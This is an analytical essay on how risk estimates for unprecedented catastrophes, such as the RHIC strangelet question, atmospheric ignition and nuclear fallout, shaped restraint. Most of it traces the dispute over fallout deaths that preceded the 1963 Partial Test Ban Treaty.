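# How quantitative risk estimates shape international agreement to restrain dangerous technologies

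## How risk is estimated for an event that has never happened

Scientists and campaigners have several times asked governments to give up or limit a technology because of a calculated harm that nobody had yet seen. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, came after years of dispute over how many people fallout would kill. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came after a dispute over ozone loss and skin cancer. People have made similar arguments about nuclear arsenals, experiments with dangerous viruses and, most recently, artificial intelligence. An insurer can price the risk of a house fire from the record of past fires, but there is no such record for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so the risk has to be estimated in another way.

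A *risk estimate* states the probability of a harm, its size, or both. Advocates often have only one of the two. A *consequence estimate* gives the harm that would follow if the event happened ("a war on this scale would kill 10 million people"), but not how likely the event is. A *probability estimate* gives the chance of the event over a stated period. A chance of one in a thousand per year, for example, is nearly one in ten per century. The *expected loss* is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. *Comparative risk assessment* compares two hazards, or the danger of acting with the danger of not acting.

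The word "threshold" is confusing because people use it for different quantities. Suppose a factory gas might, in large enough amounts, tip a region into permanent drought. The *danger point* is the tonnage at which the drought would begin, a fact about nature that may be poorly known or may not exist. The *acceptable-risk threshold* is the chance of drought that a government is willing to accept, which is a value judgement. The *treaty limit* is the tonnage that negotiators write into an agreement. They may choose it because inspectors can measure it or because the largest producer will sign nothing lower, so it may be far from the danger point.

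### Where the probability comes from

The crudest evidence is that the event has not happened. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, eighty years without a disaster rule out only yearly probabilities above about 4 per cent. That record is consistent with nearly any risk a government would care about.

Analysts can get more information from the same history by counting near misses. Suppose a warning system produced five serious false alarms in fifty years, and each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in a launch. The yearly chance of a launch is then 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The count comes from records, which may be incomplete because of secrecy, but the 1 per cent is somebody's judgement, because no recorded alarm led to a launch. Two people reading the same file can disagree about whether an incident was a narrow escape or proof that the safeguards worked.

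To build a fault tree, the analyst starts from the disaster to be avoided and works backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. The analyst multiplies the chances of events that must all happen, and adds the chances of events when any one of them is enough (adding is approximately right when the chances are small). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Formal risk assessments and nuclear arms control* sketches such a tree for the use of nuclear-armed hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre at very high speed after a rocket launches them. Its main branches are error, miscalculation and deliberate use. A technical error requires a false alarm and a failure to notice that it is false. A miscalculation requires high tension, a false belief that an attack is imminent, and a failure to correct that belief.

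Multiplying the chances in a fault tree can also produce errors, because each chance has to take into account the steps before it. If a crisis makes false alarms more frequent and also makes officers readier to believe them, multiplying the peacetime figures gives an answer that is far too low. Leaving out a branch does the same. The hypersonic tree carries no numbers, and the paper that presents it concedes that another team might draw a significantly different one. The paper claims only that trees let two delegations find the branch on which they differ, which they can't do when they disagree from intuition. It also observes that arms control generally does without formal risk assessment, and some people think it should stay that way. The internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, whom the paper cites, holds that nobody needs a number to see that nuclear war is unacceptable, and that action to make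 it less likely should not wait for one.

A physical model can do better than a guess when a disaster depends more on physics than on people. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up at Brookhaven in the United States, critics asked whether it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert other nuclei until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists answered partly with evidence from astronomy. Cosmic rays have produced comparable collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon still exists and stars do not explode at an unexplained rate. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of supernovae to derive a chance of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, insisted that such a figure is an upper bound, not an estimate. The true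 chance could be anything below it, including zero, as current theory implies. The bound also holds only if the assumptions about how strangelets form and move are correct. This kind of model is little help for a disaster that begins with a human decision.

The remaining method is expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. They give their estimates separately, explain them, see one another's reasons and revise. The organisers may also score them on questions with known answers to find out who is overconfident. The method is useful because it yields a number for any question, but that is also a weakness. Nobody has a track record in forecasting events that happen once or never, and ten specialists who have read the same papers do not give ten independent estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave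 before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that such numbers are necessary because doing nothing is also a choice, so decision-makers have to work with rough and contested probabilities.

### When restraint pays for itself

Restraint is worth its price when the reduction in probability, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the benefit forgone:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > B

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of disaster without restraint, p₁ is the yearly chance with restraint, L is the loss if disaster happens, and B is the benefit people give up each year, in the same units as L.

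If an activity has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 10 million deaths, the expected loss is 10,000 deaths a year, and a measure that halves the chance saves an expected 5,000 lives a year. If the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the same measure could save an expected 500 to 50,000 lives a year. Suppose the measure also means giving up a benefit that people value as highly as 2,000 lives a year. It is then not worthwhile if it saves 500 lives, but clearly worthwhile if it saves 5,000, so two honest analysts can read the same evidence and recommend opposite policies. Someone who gives equal weight to 500, 5,000 and 50,000 should expect the measure to save 18,500 lives a year, and nearly all of that average comes from the highest figure.

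A small probability of catastrophe can look less reassuring when it is multiplied by the number of people who would die. Kent did this for RHIC. With 6 billion people alive, a chance of 2 in 100 million allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and the most conservative bound from the other group of physicists, Busza and colleagues, allows for 60,000. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population. Kent replied that he thought no one would license a physics experiment that was certain to kill exactly 120 people, and that, since people are usually averse to risk, a gamble with the same expected deaths is at least as bad. His argument seems right, but it concerns only what the bound alone can justify. Busza and colleagues eventually rested their case on theoretical reasons for thinking that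 dangerous strangelets do not exist, which Kent did not address.

A standard objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that the test forbids almost anything once somebody claims a large enough disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answer with the case of dropping a pencil. No plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world, so the world is as likely to end because someone did *not* drop it, and the expected losses cancel. That disposes of pencils. It does not dispose of a critic who supplies a mechanism, however far-fetched, and then everything hangs on how small a probability anyone can credibly state. (The test also assumes a single party making the decision, and rival states face a harder one.)

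### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very small probabilities have a problem of their own. A scientist who calculates that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance has really given the chance *if the calculation is sound*. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The probability that matters is then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the published figure. P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if it does.

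Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe still has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the roughly one in a billion that comes from the argument being sound. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure.

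If anything, one in a thousand looks like a low estimate of the rate of serious mistakes in scientific papers. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study of a medical database, which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would deserve retraction if all journals received the same scrutiny as the top ones. Physicists also make serious mistakes, even when lives depend on the answer. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they left the contribution of the isotope lithium-7 out of their model. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues takes about thirty steps. If each step has a one in ten thousand chance of error, there is a 0.3 per cent chance that at least one is wrong, which is far higher than the risk the argument estimates.

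That argument had a flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected the calculation for this and found that the risk was even smaller, below one in a trillion per year. But by then RHIC had run for five years on a safety case whose flaw had gone unnoticed.

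Allowing for the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong matters most when the estimated risk is very small. Physicists have published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest machine, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No human reasoning is so reliable that its chance of error is that small. The correction hardly matters for large estimates. Ord and colleagues give the example of an estimate of 10 per cent that moves to 10.001 per cent.

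The weakest term in the formula is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Someone who believes that this probability is still one in a billion can use that number and recover the original estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that very little is known about what value to use, so they ask what value a defender of the collider would need. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a flaw is one in ten thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they want to see an argument for that. This shifts the burden of proof more than it measures the risk. Their suggested remedy is more useful in practice. A second argument that does not depend on the first leaves less room for error, and they credit Giddings and Mangano's black-hole safety study with combining three.

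### Three in a million

The first well-known acceptable-risk threshold for a global catastrophe comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 a group of physicists around J. Robert Oppenheimer met at Berkeley to study the weapon. Edward Teller, who was already interested in a larger bomb that would use the heat of fission to fuse light nuclei, asked whether that heat might also ignite the nitrogen in the air. Oppenheimer took the question seriously enough to travel halfway across the country by train to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded that only further experiments could rule out a runaway reaction. In an interview printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Hans Bethe, the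 group's authority on fusion, recalled studying the problem and finding ignition "just incredibly unlikely".

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report of 1946, a year after the first test. They looked for a danger point, a temperature at which burning nitrogen would produce energy faster than the hot air lost it. Fusing nuclei pass energy to electrons, the electrons radiate it as X-rays, and the air is transparent to X-rays, so the energy escapes. The three chose assumptions that favored ignition, supposing for instance that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as readily as their size allows. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reproduces, puts the lowest ratio of loss to gain at about 1.6. This bothered them a little, though it applied only at tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than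 any bomb then in prospect could reach. As Kent notes, they also left open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and asked for more work.

Another group, under Gregory Breit, repeated the analysis in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and reached essentially the same conclusion. Physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the reactions and found fusion less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. In the 1970s scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated what it would take for a bomb to ignite the ocean. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood reported in 1979 that the ocean would need twenty times its actual deuterium and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons.

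Nobody in this line of work produced a probability. One appeared in 1959, in an article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, Compton would not have gone ahead if calculation had shown a chance of more than "approximately three in one million" that the explosion would vaporise the Earth, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Some AI researchers have since taken this as a model.

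A threshold of three in a million is not ridiculous. The world had roughly 2.3 billion people, so that risk comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than died on an average day of the Second World War. Whether this comparison justifies the threshold depends on how much weight one gives to the people who would never have been born.

The story's other claim, that a calculation put the risk just under the limit, is much harder to believe. Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." When Kent reached him through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. He had told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, casts doubt on the interview itself, since many of Buck's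 quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent is more inclined to trust it, because Compton had every reason to correct a story that showed him gambling with the human race, and as far as Kent could find he never did.

These accounts are compatible. Compton may well have told Buck that his limit was three in a million, even if no physicist had calculated a probability to compare with it. In that case, the figure is evidence about Compton's tolerance for risk, as he remembered it long afterwards, but not about the chance of igniting the atmosphere. Horgan also reports the figure differently, as one in three million.

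### Limits in civil industry

Regulators of dangerous industries routinely set acceptable-risk thresholds before operations begin. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines and found that responsibilities were divided in much the same way in each. A government agency decides what risk is tolerable, weighing it against the benefits, and the company has to show that it meets the standard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. A hundred reactors exactly at the core-damage limit would have one such accident a century on average. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on fixed numbers. It asks for risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so the operator must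 keep making improvements until the cost of the next one would be out of all proportion to the risk it removes. This is close to applying the expected-loss test to each improvement in turn.

Under American and European certification guidance for large airliners, any failure that would destroy the aircraft should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The nuclear limit on core damage is roughly one in 90 million per hour when spread over the 8,760 hours of a year. The aviation figure is about eleven times stricter, but it applies to each kind of failure separately, whereas the reactor limit covers all the ways of damaging a core together, and core damage does not necessarily kill anyone. Airlines also fly tens of millions of hours a year, so a badly mistaken safety case tends to show up in the accident record.

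Kent tried to derive a limit on extinction risk from one used for civil hazards. British policy on nuclear waste, as he reads it, does not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. The world's population is about a billion times larger than that group, so a consistent policy would require a yearly extinction risk well below 10⁻¹⁵, or below 10⁻²² if future generations count equally. By the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, no single calculation could show that an activity meets such a limit, because the chance that the calculation contains a mistake is far larger than the limit itself. Kent did not expect agreement on such a figure. He asked, more practically, that people settle the acceptable risk before the experiment and that experts with no stake in it take part. A national regulator can impose those terms on a power company, but sovereign states have no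 regulator above them, so they have to negotiate any limit on what they build or test.

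## Deaths from fallout and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. The dispute that preceded it was about how many people would fall ill from radiation doses so small that no doctor could trace any one case to them. Reputable scientists gave estimates from roughly zero to a million. Everyone accepted that the tests released radioactivity, so they were arguing about the size of the harm rather than a small probability of disaster.

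### How fallout reaches people

Fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, leaves radioactive fragments. A hydrogen bomb also produces these fragments, because it is ignited by a fission bomb, and some designs had an outer layer of uranium that also split and greatly increased the fallout. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1957), a small bomb exploded near the ground drops most of its debris close by, while a large one throws much of it into the stratosphere, from which it falls all over the planet for a decade or so. Selwyn Lloyd, the British Foreign Secretary, told Parliament in 1957 that his country's tests would be high air bursts without heavy fallout. This was true only near the test site, because a higher explosion puts more debris into worldwide circulation.

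By the time the stratospheric debris lands, most of the short-lived material has decayed. The main remaining hazard is strontium-90, which has a half-life of 28 years and behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on pasture, cows eat it, people drink the milk, and it lodges in their bones, where it can cause bone cancer or leukaemia. Caesium-137 irradiates people from outside the body. Every nuclear explosion also releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14. This has a half-life of about 5,700 years and spreads through the atmosphere, the oceans and all living things.

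The dose to any one person was small. The Federation's committee estimated that if testing continued at the rate of the mid-1950s, strontium would eventually give the average person's bones about half as much radiation as they already received from nature. The walls of an ordinary brick house add a similar dose to the strontium.

### Whether small doses do harm

Large doses of radiation clearly caused cancer. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme and was also supposed to protect the public from it, assumed a threshold below which radiation had no effect, as with many poisons that the body can clear in small amounts. Geneticists expected no such threshold. In 1927 H. J. Muller had shown that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies in proportion to the dose, and later experiments found the same relationship down to 25 rads (a rad is a unit of radiation dose, nearly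 equal here to the older roentgen). If a mutation in a body cell can start a cancer, the risk of cancer might also rise in proportion to the dose, with no threshold.

The *linear no-threshold model* is the assumption that harm is proportional to dose, down to the smallest dose. Suppose that 100 rads causes a fatal cancer in one person in a hundred. Under this model, 0.01 rad causes a fatal cancer in one person in a million, so if each of the 2.5 billion people alive in the mid-1950s received that dose, 2,500 of them would die. If there were instead a threshold of 1 rad, below which radiation causes no cancer, none of them would die from this dose.

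The choice of model also determines which facts matter. If there is a threshold, the average dose matters little, and the main concern is people with unusually high exposures. The Federation of American Scientists pointed to parts of Wales where the soil has so little calcium that people living on local food could build up forty times the average amount of strontium. On the linear model, total harm depends only on the sum of everyone's doses. Such people hardly change that sum, and an analyst does not need to know who will receive the doses or when.

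### Two committees disagree

Fallout became a public issue in March 1954, when the Castle Bravo test produced far more energy than its designers had predicted and contaminated hundreds of people, including the crew of a Japanese tuna boat. Higuchi's *Political Fallout*, a history of the dispute, describes how the Japanese authorities tried to reassure consumers by checking tuna against the strictest available standard. They found more contaminated fish, which set off a national panic. American and Japanese officials then turned to the idea of a "permissible dose" to calm the panic.

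The US National Academy of Sciences and the British Medical Research Council each published an assessment of the danger in June 1956. Both were similarly reassuring about genetic damage. The American geneticists set a population limit of 10 rads to the reproductive organs over thirty years. The British declined to set a limit, but doubted that any authority would recommend more than 6 rads. But the two bodies disagreed strongly about the cancer risk from strontium-90. Higuchi attributes this disagreement to a mixture of scientific and regulatory concerns on each side.

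There was too little evidence to settle the disagreement. Almost all the figures on bone cancer in humans came from 44 adults whom doctors had treated with radium decades earlier. The dose was reliably known for only one case of bone cancer among them. It was about a thousand times the natural level, and three patients with three or four times that dose had not developed the disease. One case was not enough to show how the risk changed with dose. Richard Doll, a British epidemiologist who worked on radiation at the time, later recalled that the 1956 reports made it clear that the risk could not yet be estimated quantitatively.

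The disagreement led advocates of arms control in both countries to call for a suspension of tests as a precaution. It also led opponents of a ban to talk about pollution and promise a "clean" hydrogen bomb with little fission. Von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, notes that Teller, by then the leading American advocate of hydrogen bombs, used this promise to turn President Eisenhower against a test ban.

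### Lewis's leukaemia estimate

Edward Lewis, a fruit-fly geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, supplied the missing risk estimate for leukaemia. *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout* (Caron, 2003) describes how he combined data on four groups: survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, patients who had received X-rays for a disease of the spine, infants treated for an enlarged thymus, and American radiologists. In *Science* in May 1957, he reported about 2 extra cases of leukaemia a year per million people for each rad of exposure, and no sign of a threshold.

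Lewis's best evidence against a threshold came from radiologists. They had absorbed their radiation slowly, perhaps a tenth of a rad a day or less, yet had about as much leukaemia per rad as the bomb survivors, who received theirs at once. But a tenth of a rad a day is over two hundred times the natural background, whereas fallout added only a fraction of the background. Lewis had no data between those levels and had to extrapolate his straight line from one to the other. George Beadle, who headed his department, wrote the same year that the figures were consistent with both a straight line and a threshold at low levels. Graham DuShane, the editor of *Science*, was less careful. He claimed in an editorial called "Loaded Dice" that leukaemia deaths from fallout could now be calculated "within narrow limits", although Lewis's own first estimate, eighteen months earlier, had been about ten times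 higher.

Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who campaigned against testing, used the figure before Lewis published it. When asked after a lecture in Chicago how much harm fallout did, he answered that the effect was relatively small, and added that one more British hydrogen bomb, with 5 megatons of fission, would cause 1,000 deaths from leukaemia. He had started from a lifetime risk of about five in a million from 50 megatons of fission, which comes to roughly 10,000 cases in a world of 2.5 billion people, and took a tenth of that for the single bomb. A reporter was in the room, and Willard Libby, the chemist who spoke for the Atomic Energy Commission, soon wrote to ask for the calculation.

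Libby had already replied to Albert Schweitzer, the medical missionary and Nobel peace laureate, who had condemned the tests in a broadcast that April. Schweitzer objected that the tests were harming health and taking lives across the whole world for the military security of a few nations. Libby answered that living a mile above sea level doubles a person's dose of cosmic rays, yet places like Denver had no epidemic of cancer, and that some kinds of brick expose people to many times more radiation than fallout does. He called the risk "extremely small compared with other risks" that people accept as part of life, and contrasted it with the "terrible risk" of giving up the weapons programme. Caron points out that nobody had looked carefully for the effects of natural radiation that Libby failed to find. Fallout could also meet his standard of causing no epidemic while killing a thousand more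 people a year, because those deaths would go unnoticed among the world's other cancers.

Teller went further. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* quotes his claim, made with the physicist Albert Latter, that worldwide fallout is as dangerous as being "one ounce overweight". The two men also thought that small doses might conceivably be helpful. In a televised debate with Pauling in February 1958, Teller argued that nobody had proven the danger, but his case rested mainly on strategy. He said that any harm from the tests was slight compared with that of a nuclear war, which testing helped to prevent, but he didn't quantify either risk. Lewis recalled that the commission also sent officials to *Science* to demand a rebuttal of his paper and alerted the two critics who attacked it a year later, both of whom worked at the commission's laboratories.

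Much of this dispute was about presentation. The Federation's committee stated its findings in pairs, comparing the dose from fallout with natural radiation and then estimating the harm. If testing continued, the genetic dose would be about a thirtieth of the natural dose, the same as the increase from moving from sea level to a thousand feet. The bombs already exploded would also kill thousands of people through genetic damage, more likely tens of thousands and perhaps hundreds of thousands. For strontium, the committee estimated that the average dose from tests through 1956 was a small fraction of background radiation, and that it would cause 60,000 cancers if there was no threshold. Both kinds of statement were correct, but the committee observed that people who wanted to go on testing tended to choose the comparison with natural radiation, while people who wanted a treaty tended to choose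 the estimate of harm.

Its members also noticed that the phrase "permissible dose" is ambiguous. It can mean a dose that does no harm, and for genetic damage they thought no such dose existed. Or it can mean a dose whose harm the exposed people accept in return for some benefit, as a patient accepts an X-ray. People in countries that tested no weapons had not accepted the harm from fallout. The committee nevertheless gave fallout only "moderate weight" and thought governments should decide about testing mainly on other grounds.

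### Sakharov's half a million

The Soviet weapons designer Andrei Sakharov argued in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (1958) that even a perfectly clean bomb would kill people, because its neutrons would still produce carbon-14.

He first worked out how many neutrons a megaton of explosive energy releases, about 2.25 × 10²⁶, nearly the same for fission and fusion. He then needed to know how much radiation the resulting carbon-14 would deliver over thousands of years. Following the carbon through air, sea and living things would have been very difficult, so he used the natural supply as a guide. Cosmic rays produce carbon-14 at a known and steady rate, and a gram of carbon in living matter has a known and steady radioactivity. The ratio of the two gives the number of decays that each new atom will eventually contribute to each gram of carbon,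 about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Multiplying by the number of neutrons gives 4.5 million decays per gram. Carbon makes up about 18 per cent of the body's weight, and from the energy of each decay Sakharov arrived at 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgen per person per megaton. (His own inputs give a slightly lower figure, about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴.)

The next step was to convert the dose into illness. About 2 per cent of births involved a hereditary disease, and geneticists attributed 5 per cent of mutations to natural radiation, which amounts to 10 roentgens over a lifetime. That gives 0.02 × 0.05 ÷ 10, or one hereditary illness per 10,000 people for each roentgen. For cancer he chose a rate of the same order, supported by leukaemia among radiologists, for which he used the same yearly rate as Lewis. He thought radiation might also shorten life, weaken immunity and breed more dangerous viruses. His separate guesses added up to 6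 × 10⁻⁴ cases per roentgen, but he used half of that:

30 billion people × 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgen × 3 × 10⁻⁴ cases per roentgen ≈ 6,600 victims per megaton

Sakharov estimated that strontium and caesium raised the toll from radioactive carbon by half, to about 10,000 victims per megaton. He put the tests so far at 50 megatons, which meant that 500,000 people would die or fall seriously ill. He could not rule out a million, and he estimated that each further year of testing would add 200,000 to 300,000.

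Sakharov assumed an average world population of 30 billion over thousands of years, ten or eleven times the 1958 population. With the 1958 population, his estimate of 6,600 carbon-14 victims per megaton would fall to about 600. The timescale matters even more. Carbon-14 has an average life of about 8,000 years, and Sakharov gave a victim in the distant future the same weight as one in 1958. Counting only the first century would reduce the 6,600 victims to about 80, even with 30 billion people. As von Hippel notes, the carbon from all 50 megatons would at first harm only about 40 people a year. The strontium and caesium cases, about a third of the half million, would occur among people alive at the time and their children.

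People who value a life in the year 5000 as much as one today can accept Sakharov's method, although medicine might have made many of those cancers curable by then. Anyone who cites the figure of 500,000 should also say when those people are expected to fall ill.

In 1990 the physicist Frank von Hippel added an appendix to a reprint of Sakharov in which he compared each assumption with newer estimates.

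| Quantity | 1958 calculation | 1990 recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon-14 dose per person per megaton | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgen | 5 × 10⁻⁴ rad |
| Future population | 30 billion | 10 billion |
| Serious illnesses per roentgen or rad | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Victims of carbon-14 per megaton | 6,600 | about 10,000 |

Sakharov's estimate of the total dose was about four times too high and his estimate of the rate of illness about six times too low, so the errors nearly cancelled, partly by luck. He attributed a third of the harm to hereditary disease, but later studies found no demonstrable genetic harm in the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors. Nearly all of the harm in the modern estimate is cancer, about half of it fatal.

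Sakharov also had the tonnage wrong. The true total by the end of 1957 was about 95 megatons, for which his method gives nearly a million victims. By 1980, when atmospheric testing ended everywhere, the total was 440 megatons. Von Hippel estimated in 2022 that the carbon-14 from these tests would cause 1.3 to 5.2 million serious illnesses over thousands of years. Like Sakharov, he used the linear model. No survey will ever confirm his estimate, because the variation in cancer from other causes is far larger than the effect he predicts.

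Sakharov's figure had almost no political effect. The American government was translating the journal, but nobody in the West had heard of him and his paper drew no public attention. Pauling reached a similar conclusion about carbon-14 a few months later, estimating that 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with gross physical or mental defects. When Sakharov objected to further tests, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people.

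### The United Nations, milk and teeth

The United States and Britain had sponsored a United Nations scientific committee on radiation partly to keep the question of fallout separate from that of a test ban. They had the best research and expected to steer the committee to a reassuring conclusion. Higuchi describes how Japanese and Soviet members gradually weakened American and British influence between 1956 and 1958. Japanese scientists had found highly contaminated rice, which made Asians look like victims of Western bombs. Soviet physicists and geneticists were helping their government's campaign for a test ban, but they also wanted to defend genetics at home against Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose followers rejected it.

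The committee did not settle the dispute over thresholds. A United Nations working paper on bone-marrow exposure sets out the threshold case and the linear case separately, and the 1958 report predicted doses from testing under several assumptions. Even so, the committee had moved far from the Atomic Energy Commission's earlier assurance that fallout was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way to human beings". Higuchi believes the new understanding of fallout contributed to the decisions that led to a moratorium. The three powers stopped testing in November 1958 and did not resume until September 1961.

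During the moratorium people began to measure fallout for themselves. Residents and scientists in places such as Minnesota and Wales resented the government's control of the information, so they tested local food, and they found unusually contaminated wheat and milk. Officials had to admit that their assurances had a weak scientific basis. In St Louis, where the milk contained a lot of strontium, a citizens' committee began collecting baby teeth at the end of 1958 and eventually received over 300,000. Its first results, in 1961, showed that children born later in the early 1950s had roughly three times as much strontium in their teeth as those born a few years before.

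These surveys measured exposure, not illness, and did not settle whether small doses cause cancer. For the same amount of calcium, plants contained about seven times as much strontium as milk did, because cows pass on calcium more readily than strontium. Still, parents did not need to know the risk from a given dose to object to radioactive metal in their children's teeth. Officials also had no natural level of strontium-90 to compare the fallout with. Nuclear tests raised the natural level of carbon-14 by only about 2 per cent, and it attracted much less attention, although Sakharov estimated that it would do twice the damage of strontium and caesium together.

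### "Not a statistical issue"

Senator John F. Kennedy adopted the linear model three years before the treaty. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at Wisconsin Association of Student Councils*, Kennedy (1960) conceded that past tests did not seriously threaten mankind as a whole, but said there was no "minimum permissible dose" of radiation. He argued that the harm might be "too small to measure with statistics" but would still matter greatly in moral terms. If the United States had to test again, he wanted it to test underground and in outer space, with only certain small weapons tested in the upper atmosphere.

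Kennedy (1963) returned to the argument as president in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, televised the day after negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty. He granted that the number of children with leukaemia or bone cancer "might seem statistically small to some" in comparison with natural hazards. But he said fallout was not a natural hazard and "it is not a statistical issue." He argued that the loss of one life, or the malformation of one baby born long after his audience had died, should concern everyone. He added that the tests polluted the air of all nations without their knowledge or consent.

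Kennedy gave no estimate of deaths from fallout. He accepted the first of the Federation's two conclusions, that the added risk was small, but denied that its size mattered. This let him avoid the argument between Lewis and the Atomic Energy Commission, because in his view the treaty was justified whether fallout killed a thousand people or a hundred thousand. He can't have applied this principle strictly, because in the same speech he mentioned the atmospheric tests his own government had carried out the year before and promised to resume them if other countries' actions required it.

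### What moved the governments

Historians usually treat the treaty as a first step in controlling nuclear arms. In *Roundtable on Toshihiro Higuchi*, Holloway, Dorsey and colleagues (2024) credit Higuchi with a wholly new view of it, as a response to a global environmental crisis. Higuchi argues that a proposal for arms control turned into a "dual-purpose initiative" against the arms race and pollution. He attributes this change to what he calls the politics of risk, a worldwide struggle over how uncertain the harm was, who could accept it and what governments should do about it. In the treaty's preamble, the three governments declared their wish to end "the contamination of man's environment".

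The record of testing complicates the idea that estimates of deaths from fallout led governments to restraint. By 1961 Lewis's estimate was four years old and strontium in milk was a public scandal. The United States and the Soviet Union then exploded 264 megatons in two years, nearly three times everything tested before 1958. At Sakharov's rate, those tests would cause 2.6 million more victims. Fear of fallout may have made leaders uncomfortable, but it did not stop them from testing when they thought their security required it.

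The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is an obvious alternative explanation for the treaty, which followed within a year. Von Hippel partly credits the crisis, along with the worldwide protests. The crisis probably explains some of the timing, but it does not explain why the treaty banned some tests and not others. Britain and the United States had already proposed a limited ban in 1959 and again in 1961.

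Ease of detection better explains why the treaty exempted underground tests. Kennedy said the treaty covered only tests that the United States could police by itself, whereas a ban on underground tests would have required inspections that the Soviet government refused. But governments had secretly monitored fallout from one another's tests for military intelligence since the early years of the arms race. If the ability to detect tests had been enough to secure agreement, they could have signed the same treaty in the mid-1950s.

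By 1963 both sides could also test underground. During the moratorium, American opponents of arms control had developed the technique to contain fallout without giving up tests. Soviet scientists, torn between national security and the hazard of fallout, developed their own methods later. According to Arms Control Wonk, Khrushchev was ready to accept a ban on atmospheric tests once his scientists could show him that underground tests were enough to improve their weapons. When the talks stalled over the number of inspections, Sakharov urged his government to accept a ban on all but underground tests, and this time it agreed.

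The estimated harm per megaton hardly changed between 1958 and 1963, but the benefit that governments would give up by ending atmospheric tests fell sharply, which is probably the main reason they signed when they did. Fallout still mattered, because without public alarm about it they would have had much less reason to move tests underground, which at first was harder than testing in the air. Higuchi seems to be right on this point. Fallout made atmospheric tests hard to defend politically, and underground testing then let governments stop them while giving up little.

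The size of the estimates had much less to do with the treaty. The treaty banned testing in certain places rather than limiting radiation or megatons, so a government that accepted the linear model and one that believed in a threshold could both sign without agreeing on how many people a megaton kills. But the estimates seem to have made it impossible to keep claiming that fallout killed no one. Higuchi also records that this solution had a drawback, because underground tests hid the continuing arms race and its damage to health and the environment from public view.

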